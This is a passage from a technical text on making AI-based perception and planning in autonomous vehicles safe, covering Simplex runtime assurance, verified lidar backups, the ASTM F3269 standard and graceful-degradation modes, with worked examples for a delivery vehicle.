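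Explicit interfaces also lose information. A list of objects and positions has no field for a pedestrian's turned head, but the hundreds of learned numbers inside a network might reflect it. An end-to-end system could in principle learn to drive more slowly in uncertain situations without an explicit definition of uncertainty.

*SUPER-AD* (Ryu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that current end-to-end planners treat their own perception as reliable. It gives such a planner an explicit map of where the vehicle can drive, with an uncertainty estimate for each point, and uses the map to penalize paths through uncertain areas. On difficult and safety-critical scenes, this raised the driving score from 59.7 to 69.2 out of 100. Most of the gain came from the map itself, since a version without uncertainty scored 66.6. The form of the uncertainty estimate also mattered, because attaching it to road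 boundary lines instead gave a score of only 59.0.

The main argument for explicit interfaces is that they can be tested. An engineer can compare a stated 2 per cent chance of error with the observed error rate, or set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of collision. Neither is possible with a list of learned numbers that has no agreed meaning. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026), an article by a director at General Motors, says that modular systems need less data and are easier to inspect and validate than end-to-end systems, but cope less well with new places and rare situations. The article gives no measurements.

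Several companies now combine the two designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that exchange learned numbers and train together. The system also produces explicit objects and road features, which Waymo uses to check driving decisions on the road. Waymo (2026) adds that a separate AI-based safety system monitors every path the driving software proposes. General Motors also uses a shared network that produces readable tracks and maps, and applies rules directly to the planned path.

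Neither side has shown that its design is safer because of how its components communicate. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's head of onboard software warning that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", and reports that Waymo has driven more than 200 million driverless miles. That record supports Waymo's system as a whole, but does not isolate the effect of the interfaces between its components. A fair test would train both designs on the same data and compare how often they fail in rare situations.

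For the delivery vehicle, a combined design is the more cautious choice, because the planner can use learned information while other components check explicit estimates. Those checks are weaker if they rely on the same network as the planner. In General Motors' design, the rules can use tracks from the shared network. If such a network failed to detect the woman with the umbrella, the planner could choose a path through her, and the rules could not reject it because they would have no track of her.

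## Backing the AI component with a simpler verified one

A check on an AI component needs a source of information that fails in different circumstances from the component. Engineers have tried to provide such a source by copying components, writing several versions of a program, and keeping a simple backup for a complex one. The simple backup suits AI components best.

### Copies, versions and recovery blocks

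The classic protection against hardware faults is to run three identical units on the same input and take a majority vote. If each unit is wrong with probability ε and they fail independently, the vote is wrong with probability

3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³

*Realizing and Refining Architectural Tactics* (Scott and Kazman, 2009) gives the example of a component with an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which voting reduces to about 3 in a million. Three copies of the delivery vehicle's detector would not achieve this because they contain the same learned numbers. Given the same picture, all three miss the woman with the umbrella, so the vote is wrong as often as a single copy.

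In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, in the hope that the units will differ, and a voter compares the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently, using 27 separately written versions. CMU based its conclusion that different teams make similar mistakes on this experiment, so voting helps less than the formula suggests. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) adds that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

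Cost was the other obstacle to N-version programming. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have started experimenting with it again because language models have made programs cheap to write. But the versions can still share mistakes, and if one model writes them all, it may well repeat the same mistake in each.

A recovery block runs one program at a time. *Software Fault Tolerant* (Alsarraj, 2025) describes how an executive runs the primary program and an acceptance test checks the result. If the result fails, the executive tries the next program in a ranked list of less efficient alternates. Many real-time versions include a timer that catches a program that takes too long. *Fault-Tolerant Software for Real-Time Applications* (Hecht) requires the alternates to be deliberately different from the primary program, and the error detection to be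 as independent as possible of the programs it protects.

A recovery block also undoes the failed attempt by restoring earlier data. A vehicle can restore its data, but it cannot undo the 5 metres it has just driven, so in a physical system the alternate has to take over while it can still prevent an accident.

Sha (2001) questioned the widely held belief that diversity makes software robust, because development resources are limited. A team that writes three complex versions can spend only a third of its time on each. Sha proposed "using simplicity to control complexity" instead. The team leaves the complex program unverified and puts its verification effort into a simple program that can take over.

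### The Simplex architecture

Sha's idea is the basis of the Simplex architecture, the best-known form of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified component can override a complex, unverified one. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating controllers during operation. It has three parts:

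- **The capable controller** performs well but comes without any proof of safety. It may contain AI components.
- **The safe controller** does less, but engineers have verified it.
- **The decision module** chooses which of the two controls the system.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the two controllers don't need to provide the same functions. The delivery vehicle's capable controller has to navigate through a town, but its safe controller may only have to brake.

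The design depends on the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the safe controller can still keep the system safe. At each check, the decision module works as follows:

1. It receives a proposed command from the capable controller.
2. It calculates which states the system could reach under that command before the next check.
3. If all these states are in the recoverable set, it passes the command on.
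4. If any of them is outside, it hands control to the safe controller immediately.

The system has to switch to the safe controller before it leaves the recoverable set, because outside that set the controller may be unable to prevent an accident.

### A switching condition for the vehicle

Suppose a faster model of the delivery vehicle drives at 15 metres a second. It starts to brake after 0.5 seconds and then slows by 6 metres per second squared. To stop, it needs

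15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 26 metres

Suppose also that its verified detector is certain to find an obstacle only within 20 metres. At 15 metres a second the vehicle is then outside the recoverable set even on a road that looks empty, because an obstacle could be 21 metres ahead. If L is the delay, a the deceleration and D the guaranteed detection distance, the vehicle can stop in time only if

v·L + v² / (2a) ≤ D

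and solving for the speed gives

v ≤ √( (aL)² + 2aD ) − aL

With these figures, the limit is √(9 + 240) − 3 = 12.8 metres per second. The capable controller may set any speed below that.

The rule also has to allow for the time between checks. Suppose the vehicle is approaching a parked car at 12 metres a second and needs 18 metres to stop. The decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, and the capable controller can accelerate by up to 2 metres per second squared. By the next check, the vehicle could be 1.2 metres closer and need 18.5 metres to stop. The safe controller must therefore take over when the parked car is 19.7 metres away.

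Speed and distance are enough to describe this example, but a drone in wind or a car on a bend needs many more variables. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers characterise the recoverable set limits how good the switching rule can be. Conditions worked out in advance take very little computing time, but they become too cautious if the description of the set is too restrictive. The alternative is to compute the reachable states during operation, but the computation has to finish in the time available for each decision.

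### A lidar detector that watches the learned one

A safe controller cannot brake for an obstacle that has not been detected. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) therefore apply the Simplex idea to perception in *Perception Simplex*. They reviewed four fatal crashes with public investigation reports, and in all but the Tempe crash, the vehicle had not detected the obstacle.

Their safety layer uses a classical algorithm called Depth Clustering on data from a lidar, whose laser beams fan out one above the other. The line between the points where two neighbouring beams land is nearly horizontal on flat ground and vertical on an upright obstacle. The algorithm starts with the lowest beam, which it assumes lands on the ground, and works upwards. Once the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it treats that point and all higher ones as part of an obstacle.

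If the sensor is at height H, a beam that points down at an angle ξ is at height H − D·tan ξ at horizontal distance D. Bansal and colleagues use this geometry to prove that the algorithm detects an upright obstacle if two beams hit it, or if one beam hits it and the slope from the last ground point is steep enough. Beams 0.3 degrees apart are 10 centimetres apart at 20 metres and 39 centimetres apart at 75 metres, so the smallest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to detect grows with distance.

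The safety layer does not need to identify an obstacle, since the vehicle must avoid it whatever it is. The layer needs only the distance to the obstacle, a limit on how much that distance may be overestimated, and the line on the road that the vehicle must not cross. Underestimating the distance delays the vehicle but does not cause a collision.

The learned driving software normally controls the vehicle. For each obstacle the lidar algorithm finds, the safety layer checks whether the learned detector also reported something there. If it didn't, the safety layer checks whether the vehicle could collide with the obstacle before stopping, and applies the emergency brake if so. The safety layer also limits the vehicle's speed with the formula above.

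### How well the guarantee held

Bansal and colleagues ran the lidar algorithm on 16 randomly chosen clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. The scenes contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision and were not too close for the main lidar. The algorithm adequately detected 7,402 of them, according to an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and counted none as a real miss, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to one vehicle that the algorithm had split into two objects.

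There were no misses in those 7,565 cases. Because the same obstacles appear in successive scans, the cases were not independent, so this result does not support the upper limit of 0.06 per cent on the miss rate, at 99 per cent confidence, that independent cases would. The people who judged the doubtful cases had also designed the system.

They then tested the whole system in a driving simulator, with a stationary car ahead and a fault that hid it from the learned software. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high and a braking deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared, the formula gave a safe speed of 17.7 metres per second. Below that speed, the outcomes matched those of an ideal vehicle that braked from the first moment, but above it the system had more collisions than the ideal vehicle.

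The calculation used a delay of only 0.01 seconds. In separate measurements, obstacle detection took up to 0.038 seconds and the fault checks up to 0.010 seconds. Adding these lowers the safe speed slightly, to 17.4 metres a second, but neither figure includes the wait for the next lidar scan.

### A proof is only as good as its assumptions

A verified component can fail as badly as a learned one when the conditions of its proof don't hold. The lidar proof requires every beam that meets a solid object within range to return a strong enough signal. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A lidar that reaches 75 metres in clear air reaches 7.5 metres in haze, so the faster delivery vehicle must slow to 7 metres a second. In dense fog the range is 0.75 metres, less than the height of a roof-mounted sensor above the road, so the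 guarantee no longer holds.

The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the ground, not the later steps that remove noise and group points into objects. A fault in the noise filter could still remove the points that represent a person.

The most important restriction for the delivery vehicle is that the guarantee covers only obstacles that stand still or move away. The vehicle takes 2.5 seconds to stop from 12 metres a second, and a pedestrian can walk 3.75 metres in that time. The lidar algorithm does not classify objects, so it cannot distinguish a child at the kerb from a litter bin. The safety layer will brake for bins if it assumes that every unreported object might walk into the road, but it may not brake for the child in time if it assumes that none will.

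The usual reply is that such assumptions are explicit. An engineer can measure visibility and lower the speed limit, or keep the vehicle off streets where people cross. Nobody can list the conditions under which a learned detector always works. Explicit assumptions are an advantage, but only if something checks them during operation. Otherwise the vehicle will keep driving when fog makes the guarantee invalid.

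The safety layer also has a deliberately narrow task. It protects against obstacles the learned software misses, but not against bad decisions about obstacles the software has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes as long as the learned software misses the deer and releases the brake once the software detects it, even if the car then hits the deer. It does so because swerving or braking harder might cause a worse collision with other traffic, and the safety layer cannot judge that risk.

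### What false alarms cost

Suppose the lidar detector wrongly reports an obstacle in the vehicle's path once in 10,000 scans. At ten scans a second, the vehicle would brake hard unnecessarily about every 17 minutes, and the traffic behind might hit it each time.

The safety layer could wait for two successive scans to agree. If the false reports were independent, it would then brake unnecessarily about once in 116 days of driving. But steam or spray from a lorry lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so the real improvement would be smaller. The extra scan also adds 0.1 seconds to the delay, which lowers the speed limit from 12.8 to 12.3 metres a second.

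*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) aims to reduce unnecessary stops while keeping the guarantee. Its safety layer can request a different plan from the learned software before braking, and it can also use some of that software's outputs.

### Asking for a new plan before braking

In Perception Simplex, the only response to a missed obstacle is to brake. Synergistic Simplex adds a second chance for the learned software:

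1. The learned software proposes an action.
2. If the action satisfies the safety constraints, the vehicle carries it out.
3. If not, the safety layer converts the constraints into a form that the planner can use, such as the position of the missed obstacle, and requests a new action.
4. If the new action satisfies the constraints, the vehicle carries it out.
5. If it does not, the safety layer applies its own safe action, which is to brake.

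The safety theorem states that this procedure always returns an action that satisfies the constraints, given three assumptions. First, the check must be sound, meaning that it never accepts an unsafe action, although it may reject a safe one. Second, the system must start in a set of states where the safety layer always has a safe action that keeps the system within that set. Third, the safety layer must operate under the conditions for which engineers verified it.

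The proof is short because the procedure has only three possible results. The original action and the new one go ahead only if they pass the check, so both are safe if the check is sound. The safety layer's own action is safe by the second assumption.

The theorem covers a single decision, so the constraints must include staying in the recoverable set. Braking keeps the vehicle in that set by the second assumption, but the learned software's actions might not. An action could satisfy a constraint such as "no collision in the next second" and still leave the vehicle moving too fast to stop for the next obstacle.

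Replanning also takes time, which the theorem leaves out. If the faster delivery vehicle waits 0.2 seconds for a new plan before it brakes, its total delay is 0.7 seconds and its speed limit falls from 12.8 to 11.9 metres a second. Slowing down while the planner works would recover part of that loss.

### Letting the safety layer use AI outputs

A lidar detector without lane information may trigger braking for a car parked safely in the next lane. The learned software usually has that information, but Bansal and colleagues note that safety certification standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverifiable AI outputs. They ask when an exception would preserve the safety guarantee.

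They draw the driving software as a graph in which an arrow from one function to another means that a fault can spread along it. Each function falls into one of three groups, depending on how it is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

| Type of function | Connection to the learned obstacle detector | Example | May the safety layer use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No path in either direction | Lane detection | Yes |
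| Upstream | Its output reaches the detector | Image preprocessing | No |
| Downstream | It uses the detector's output | Path planning | Not at present |

Bansal and colleagues rule out upstream functions because one fault could disable both layers. If faulty preprocessing erased a pedestrian from the image and the safety layer used the same image, neither layer would detect her. They also exclude downstream functions for now, because these would create a loop from the planner back to the safety layer, and the analysis does not cover loops.

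For an independent function, they show that a fault in the obstacle detector alone still cannot cause a failure. The result changes if lane detection also fails. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault leads to a wrong plan, f₂ the probability that an obstacle fault does, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses invented values of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5.

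| Design | Failure probability if both functions are faulty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 86% |
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 30% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 58% |

Suppose the learned software misses a person in the vehicle's lane and also places the lane boundary a metre too far to one side. Perception Simplex would brake, but Synergistic Simplex might wrongly locate the person in the next lane and only release the accelerator.

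Bansal and colleagues reply that a vehicle with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway, because it may drift into oncoming traffic, and that neither design guarantees safety in that case. They compare correct lane detection with working brakes, which every Simplex design assumes. This supports the guarantee as they define it, but the total risk can still rise, by an amount that depends on how often both functions fail together.

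That could happen quite often. "Independent" here means neither function uses the other's output, not that their errors are statistically independent. Lane and obstacle detection use the same sensors, and in the tested system they belong to one end-to-end network, so low sun or snow could affect both. An engineer could reduce the risk by letting lane information relax the response only outside a corridor around the vehicle's planned path. Within that corridor, the safety layer would always brake.

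### Results in simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the use of lane information in a simulator without other traffic, in daylight and clear weather. To imitate a detector that misses an obstacle, they recorded the learned software's actions on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present. The safety layer braked for obstacles in its own lane, released the accelerator for those in a neighbouring lane and ignored the rest. They ran each design ten times in each scene.

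| Result | Learned software alone | Perception Simplex | With lane information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in lane: runs with a collision | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in lane: routes completed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: runs with a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Obstacle in next lane: routes completed | 10 | 1 | 7 |
| Obstacle in next lane: average time, completed routes | 10.5 s | 15.3 s | 15.1 s |

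Lane information raised the number of completed routes from one to seven without causing a collision. However, the test assumed that lane detection was always correct, so it could not measure the risk added by detection errors. With an obstacle in the lane, no design completed the route because each run ended when the vehicle stopped.

The network in that simulator could not accept constraints, so the researchers tested replanning separately on the driving benchmark nuPlan. The vehicle completed the route in 29 of 39 runs (74 per cent) when the planner received information about the missed obstacle early enough to change lanes. No test has combined replanning with lane information. All the obstacles were stationary, so the results show little about how the system would handle pedestrians crossing the road.

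### The aviation standard

Aviation has turned runtime assurance into a standard. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017) was limited to unmanned aircraft. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, was still written mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also suit piloted aircraft and ground systems. It calls the unverified part the complex function, which can be a learned component or a commercial product without the usual development records. Four verified parts surround it:

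- **The input manager** checks incoming data for validity and consistency.
- **The safety monitor** decides when the complex function must give up control.
- **The switch** connects exactly one source to the output at any time.
- **The recovery function** keeps the aircraft in a safe state.

The standard separates the bounds that the aircraft must never cross from the threshold at which the monitor acts. In the parked-car example, the bound is 18 metres and the threshold is 19.7 metres. Designers have to account for every delay from the sensor input to the end of the recovery. They should also specify an acceptable false alarm rate and prevent rapid switching between the two components. The delivery vehicle could avoid rapid switching by returning control to the AI component only after it has had several metres to spare for two seconds.

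ASTM also defines coverage, in a different sense from the coverage of an interval. It is the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one recovery function work:

coverage = (all conditions with a working monitor) ∩ (all conditions with a working recovery function)

If the delivery vehicle's monitor works except in fog, and its emergency braking works except on ice, the system covers only conditions with neither fog nor ice. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the standard's revision, explain in *ASTM F3269* that designers must close any gaps with new monitors or recovery functions, or forbid operation in those conditions. They also require the protective parts to meet the assurance level the complex function would otherwise have needed. In return, a manufacturer can update the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

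One of ASTM's examples is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters. The unverified component here is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. The system leaves the pilot in control until the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then has an autopilot fly a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

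The standard is stricter about data than Synergistic Simplex, because it lets the recovery function accept only assured data from the input manager. Unassured data can become assured by passing the input manager's checks, so lane boundaries from a neural network could in principle qualify. But a range check could show only that a boundary is in a plausible place, not the right one. Comparing the boundary with an independent source, such as a surveyed map combined with an accurate position, would be a stronger check.

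ASTM warns designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. In the delivery vehicle's error budget, for example, if the learned detector misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the safety layer has to work in 1 encounter in 1,000. If the team accepts a detector that misses 1 in 10 because a backup exists, the safety layer is needed 100 times as often and must be 100 times as reliable to keep the same collision rate.

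### Functions without a simple substitute

Stopping for a solid object is unusually easy to verify because the object can be detected from its geometry. A vehicle can't tell from geometry alone whether a police officer is waving it on, a traffic light is red or a child is about to run, so these functions may have no simple, verified replacement.

Engineers can sometimes replace the function with a weaker one that is enough for safety. The lidar detector, for example, finds objects without recognising them. A vehicle that cannot reliably read a police officer's gestures could stop whenever a person stands in the road ahead, although this would block traffic. ASTM also allows a human to act as the recovery function. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a learning autopilot with a verified function that takes over if the autopilot attempts an unsafe manoeuvre. As a further backup, the pilot can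 disengage the autopilot. A human backup works only if the person has time to understand the situation, and the delivery vehicle has no driver to take over.

If no weaker function is enough, the team has to rely on statistical evidence for the AI component or restrict the operating domain to situations that don't require it. Simplex cannot make an AI component safe in situations that only that component can assess competently.

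Braking is not always a safe response either. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, and a delivery vehicle that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. A state therefore belongs in the recoverable set only if the vehicle can reach a safe place from it and has enough distance to stop. To get there, the vehicle must often keep operating at reduced levels of service.

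## Planning the steps of reduced service

In heavy rain, the delivery vehicle may detect pedestrians too unreliably to drive safely at 10 metres a second, but well enough to drive safely at 5. If its designers planned only normal driving and a full stop, it has to stop whenever it rains hard. Graceful degradation adds steps between the two, which the team defines and checks in advance. Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend it in *Graceful degradation via versions* (2007) as a complement to fault tolerance, which depends on assumptions such as a maximum number of simultaneous failures. If those assumptions don't hold, a fault-tolerant design may stop working entirely.

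### Weaker specifications in order

Herlihy and Wing (1991), in *Specifying graceful degradation*, define the idea precisely by giving a program several specifications instead of one. Each specification is paired with a set of constraints, and a stronger set allows fewer behaviours. While the program can satisfy the strongest set, it meets its preferred specification. If its environment changes so that it can satisfy only a weaker set, it may also do things that are "undesired but tolerated". They call this structure a relaxation lattice.

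For the delivery vehicle, a small lattice could depend on two assumptions: the detector misses no more people than its stated limit allows, and the motion predictor's intervals have their stated coverage.

| Detector's limit holds | Predictor's coverage holds | Delivery requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | All addresses within 30 minutes |
| Yes | No | All addresses within 45 minutes |
| No | Yes | Addresses on quiet streets within 30 minutes |
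| No | No | End the trip in a safe place |

Neither of the two middle requirements is weaker than the other, so the structure is a lattice rather than a ladder. All four rows also require the vehicle not to hit anyone, so only the delivery service gets weaker.

Machine-learning researchers use the term "graceful degradation" more narrowly. *Graceful Degradation and Related Fields* (Dymond, 2021) uses it to mean keeping the drop in a model's performance small as the data become less like its training data. One way to do this is to have the model give a coarser answer. A detector that cannot tell a cyclist from a pedestrian could report "road user", which is enough for the planner to keep the vehicle at a safe distance.

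### How much service remains

*Reliability Analysis of Gracefully Degrading Automotive Systems* (2023) explains that some researchers use a utility function because writing out every constraint is hard. *Using Architectural Properties to Model and Measure System-Wide Graceful Degradation* (Shelton and Koopman, 2002) defines utility as the benefit a system still provides. A system degrades gracefully if its utility falls gradually as components fail.

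Their first measure distinguishes only between some utility and none. Each of n components either works or has failed, which makes 2ⁿ combinations. A combination is valid if the system can still do its essential job. The score is

log₂(number of valid combinations) / n

The score is 0 if every component is indispensable and 1 if any combination works. Suppose the delivery vehicle consists of brakes, a detector, a radar and a motion predictor. It needs the brakes and at least one of the two sensors, but it can run without the predictor. Six of the 16 combinations are then valid, and the score is 0.65.

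Shelton and Koopman apply the measure to a lift that serves seven floors. A sensor at each floor detects the car's arrival, and a software backup can work this out from the car's position. Without the backups, the failure of any essential component stops the lift, yet the score falls only from 0.83 to 0.77. It stays high because 65 of the 84 components, such as button lights, are optional. A designer should therefore calculate the score for the essential components separately.

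The measure also assumes that a failed component stops producing output. A detector that leaves the woman with the umbrella off its list would count as working, so the score does not cover the unsignalled failures that make AI components difficult.

### How much to switch off

When one part fails, other parts may already have used its output. Software designers have turned the possible responses into design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems. The general pattern is to detect the error, find a lower state that the system can still reach, and move there. Three further patterns differ in how much they remove:

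| Pattern | Rule | Example in the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Remove only the failed part, and more if further errors appear | The rear camera fails, so the vehicle stops reversing but drives on |
| Pessimistic | Remove the failed part and everything it may have affected | A computer's voltage drops, so the vehicle ignores every program on that computer |
| Causal | Remove the failed part and the parts known to depend on it | The tracker fails, so the vehicle also ignores the motion predictor |

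The optimistic pattern preserves the most service but assumes that errors stay where they began. This is a poor assumption for a detector, because a wrong distance reaches the planner within a tenth of a second. The causal pattern suits a detector better, provided the team keeps an accurate record of which component uses which output. Such patterns are starting points, and the survey *Dependability Patterns* found that many published ones need completing or reworking before engineers can use them.

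### Four modes for the delivery vehicle

Designers can derive the vehicle's modes from its error budget. Let u be the uncertainty wrapper's upper limit on the chance of missing a person, including any doubt about scope. At full speed, the budget allows a miss rate of 0.1 per cent. A mode can tolerate a higher rate if it reduces the budget's other two factors: the number of dangerous encounters and the chance that the other layers fail.

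Suppose tests show that halving the speed reduces the product of those two factors tenfold, and that also using only quiet streets reduces it another fivefold. The permitted value of u is then 1 per cent at half speed and 5 per cent at half speed on quiet streets.

| Mode | Enter when | Action | Deadline | Return to the mode above when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | u is at most 0.1% | Up to 10 m/s on all streets | – | – |
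| Reduced speed | u exceeds 0.1% | Up to 5 m/s on all streets | 3 seconds | u stays below 0.05% for 2 minutes |
| Restricted route | u exceeds 1% | Up to 5 m/s on quiet streets | 2 minutes | u stays below 0.5% for 2 minutes |
| Minimal risk condition | u exceeds 5%, or there is no estimate | Park off the road, or brake in the lane if no sensor works | Start at once, stand still within 30 seconds | u stays below 2.5% for 2 minutes and a person agrees |

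With the calibration data described earlier, u is 0.46 per cent in dry daylight, so the vehicle would drive at reduced speed even in good weather. The team needs about 4,600 encounters without a miss for full service. At dusk u is 4.5 per cent, which limits the vehicle to quiet streets.

The deadlines also use up part of the error budget. If u rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent twice an hour and the vehicle takes three seconds to slow down each time, it spends six seconds an hour at up to ten times the permitted collision rate, which adds at most 1.5 per cent to the hourly risk. Two minutes an hour on busy streets with u at 5 per cent would add 13 per cent. The team therefore has to reserve part of the budget for changes of mode.

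Some faults last until somebody repairs them, so the vehicle may be unable to return to full service during a trip. Lin and colleagues (2019) deal with the same problem in software. When a program cannot regain its original behaviour after a fault, they want it to recover to an acceptable state from which it behaves almost as it did before.

### Different thresholds for entry and return

In drizzle, u might cross 1 per cent every ten seconds. With a single threshold, the vehicle would change mode each time, repeatedly turning towards quiet streets and away again. Control engineers prevent this with hysteresis, using one threshold for entering a reduced mode and a stricter one for returning from it. With the thresholds in the table, the vehicle changes to the restricted route once and stays there until u falls below 0.5 per cent.

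A minimum dwell time, here two minutes, prevents a brief improvement from restoring service too early. arc42's *feature degradation*, a guide for software architects, likewise advises restoring a feature only after its health signal has stayed healthy for a set period. The dwell time must apply only to increases in service. If u jumps above 5 per cent ten seconds after the vehicle has slowed down, the vehicle must start to park immediately.

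Strict return thresholds delay the return to full service. The vehicle needs u below 0.05 per cent, which takes about 9,200 encounters without a miss instead of 4,600. Strict thresholds can also keep the vehicle parked when u is low enough for driving on quiet streets. If it parks at dusk because of a brief camera fault, u is still 4.5 per cent once the camera recovers. A vehicle already driving could continue on quiet streets at that level, but the return threshold of 2.5 per cent keeps the parked vehicle where it is until morning. The team could let the person who approves the restart use the 5 per cent threshold instead.

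### False alarms

A monitor that checks ten pictures a second and has the lidar detector's false alarm rate of one in 10,000 raises 3.6 false alarms an hour. If each one keeps the vehicle in a lower mode for two minutes, the vehicle loses about seven minutes of normal service every hour.

Changing mode only after three alarms in a row reduces unnecessary changes, but much less so if false alarms cluster. If false alarms were independent from one picture to the next, three in a row would occur about once in 3,000 years of continuous driving. If a tenth of them come in runs of ten, because spray covers the lens for a second, the vehicle changes mode unnecessarily about once every 28 hours. That is still a hundred times less often than if it changed mode after a single alarm.

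Waiting for three pictures also delays the response to a real fault by 0.2 seconds, or 2 metres at full speed. If the monitor detects the fault in only 90 per cent of pictures, and its misses are independent, it has a 73 per cent chance of raising an alarm on each of the first three. A rule requiring three alarms in any five pictures would detect the fault within half a second in 99 per cent of cases.

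The vehicle can act before it is certain. It can release the accelerator at the first alarm, which does little harm if the alarm is false, and change mode only when the rule is satisfied.

### Choosing a mode with conditional certificates

The table of modes uses a single number, but a real vehicle must also check its brakes, its tracker and the age of its data. Conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), a method from Fraunhofer IESE, organise these checks. For each component, engineers specify one or more guarantees and attach demands that other components or the surroundings must satisfy. They verify before operation that each guarantee follows from its demands, so while driving the vehicle only has to check which demands hold.

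| Component | Guarantee | Demands |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | Misses at most 0.1% of people | Clean lens, dry daylight |
| Detector | Misses at most 1% of people | Clean lens, daylight |
| Tracker | Positions within 1 metre in 95% of cases | Detector misses at most 1%, data at most 0.8 seconds old |
| Vehicle | Safe at full service | Detector misses at most 0.1%, tracker's guarantee, working brakes |
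| Vehicle | Safe at reduced speed | Detector misses at most 1%, tracker's guarantee, working brakes |

The check starts with the sensors and works upwards. When rain begins, the detector loses its first guarantee but keeps its second. The vehicle therefore loses the guarantee for full service, and reduced speed becomes the highest mode whose demands are all met. If no guarantee for driving is left, the vehicle goes to its minimal risk condition, so that manoeuvre must not depend on the component that failed.

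This check takes very little computing time, and engineers can examine every possible outcome in advance. Suppliers can also exchange guarantees and demands without revealing how their components work. However, like the uncertainty wrapper, the method cannot allow for a condition that nobody included, such as freezing fog. Combining two correct guarantees can also give a wrong prediction if their errors are correlated, as Baral's example of position and speed shows.

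### Weakening a requirement as little as possible

ConSerts offer a fixed list of modes. *Integrating Graceful Degradation and Recovery through Requirement-driven Adaptation* (Chu, Koe and colleagues, 2024) instead has the system calculate how far it must lower its requirements. Its example is an underwater robot that inspects a pipeline while the water turns cloudy and its thrusters fail.

Each requirement is written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured values over time. Its robustness value is the margin by which the system satisfies or violates it. For example, if the thrusters must always provide more than 100 newtons and they deliver 110 and then 80, the margins are +10 and −20, and the robustness is the worse of the two, −20. Lowering the limit to 70 newtons weakens the requirement and raises the robustness to +10. The degree of weakening is the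 difference between the two robustness values, here 30.

Designers set an optimal requirement and a minimal one. For thrust these are 100 and 50 newtons. If the robot loses sight of the pipeline, it should be close to it again within 5 seconds at best and 15 at most. The system then adapts as follows:

1. A detector reports an event such as cloudy water or a failed thruster.
2. A model of the robot and its surroundings predicts the results of possible actions.
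3. An optimisation program searches for the actions and the requirement that together need the least weakening.
4. When conditions improve, the same program strengthens the requirement as much as it can.

Chu and colleagues compared this method with TOMASys, an existing framework that uses fixed responses, in 100 simulated missions with random failures. With the new method, the robot inspected an average of 86.1 metres of pipeline (standard deviation 36.7 metres), compared with 49.6 metres (standard deviation 23.3 metres) with TOMASys. The new method's results varied more, but the difference between the averages is far too large to be due to chance.

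The experiment does not show how much of the gain came from weakening requirements, because the new method also planned its actions for each situation. TOMASys always dived by a preset amount when it lost the pipeline. A fairer comparison would give both systems the same planner and let only one of them change its requirements.

The calculation added 0.35 seconds to each control cycle. This fitted within the robot's half-second cycle, but the delivery vehicle would travel 3.5 metres in that time. In less than 2 per cent of adaptation cycles, the program found no solution, so the system still needs a simple fallback.

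Chu and colleagues warn that their method does not suit hard safety requirements, such as collision avoidance in vehicles. A program that weakens requirements as little as possible could reduce the required distance to a pedestrian from 1 metre to 90 centimetres to deliver on time. The delivery vehicle could use the method for arrival times and routes within a mode, while ConSerts or a similar check determines which mode is safe.

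The simplest alternative is to drop any requirement that the system can no longer meet. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) compares this with a finer method that rewrites parts of a specification and shows that both find at least one version that works. If a parcel is late, for example, dropping the requirement would remove the delivery deadline, while rewriting it might extend the deadline by ten minutes.

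### Handing over to a person

In many designs, the last mode is a human taking over. This step is the hardest to get right because the person takes control when the situation has already become difficult, and may not know why.

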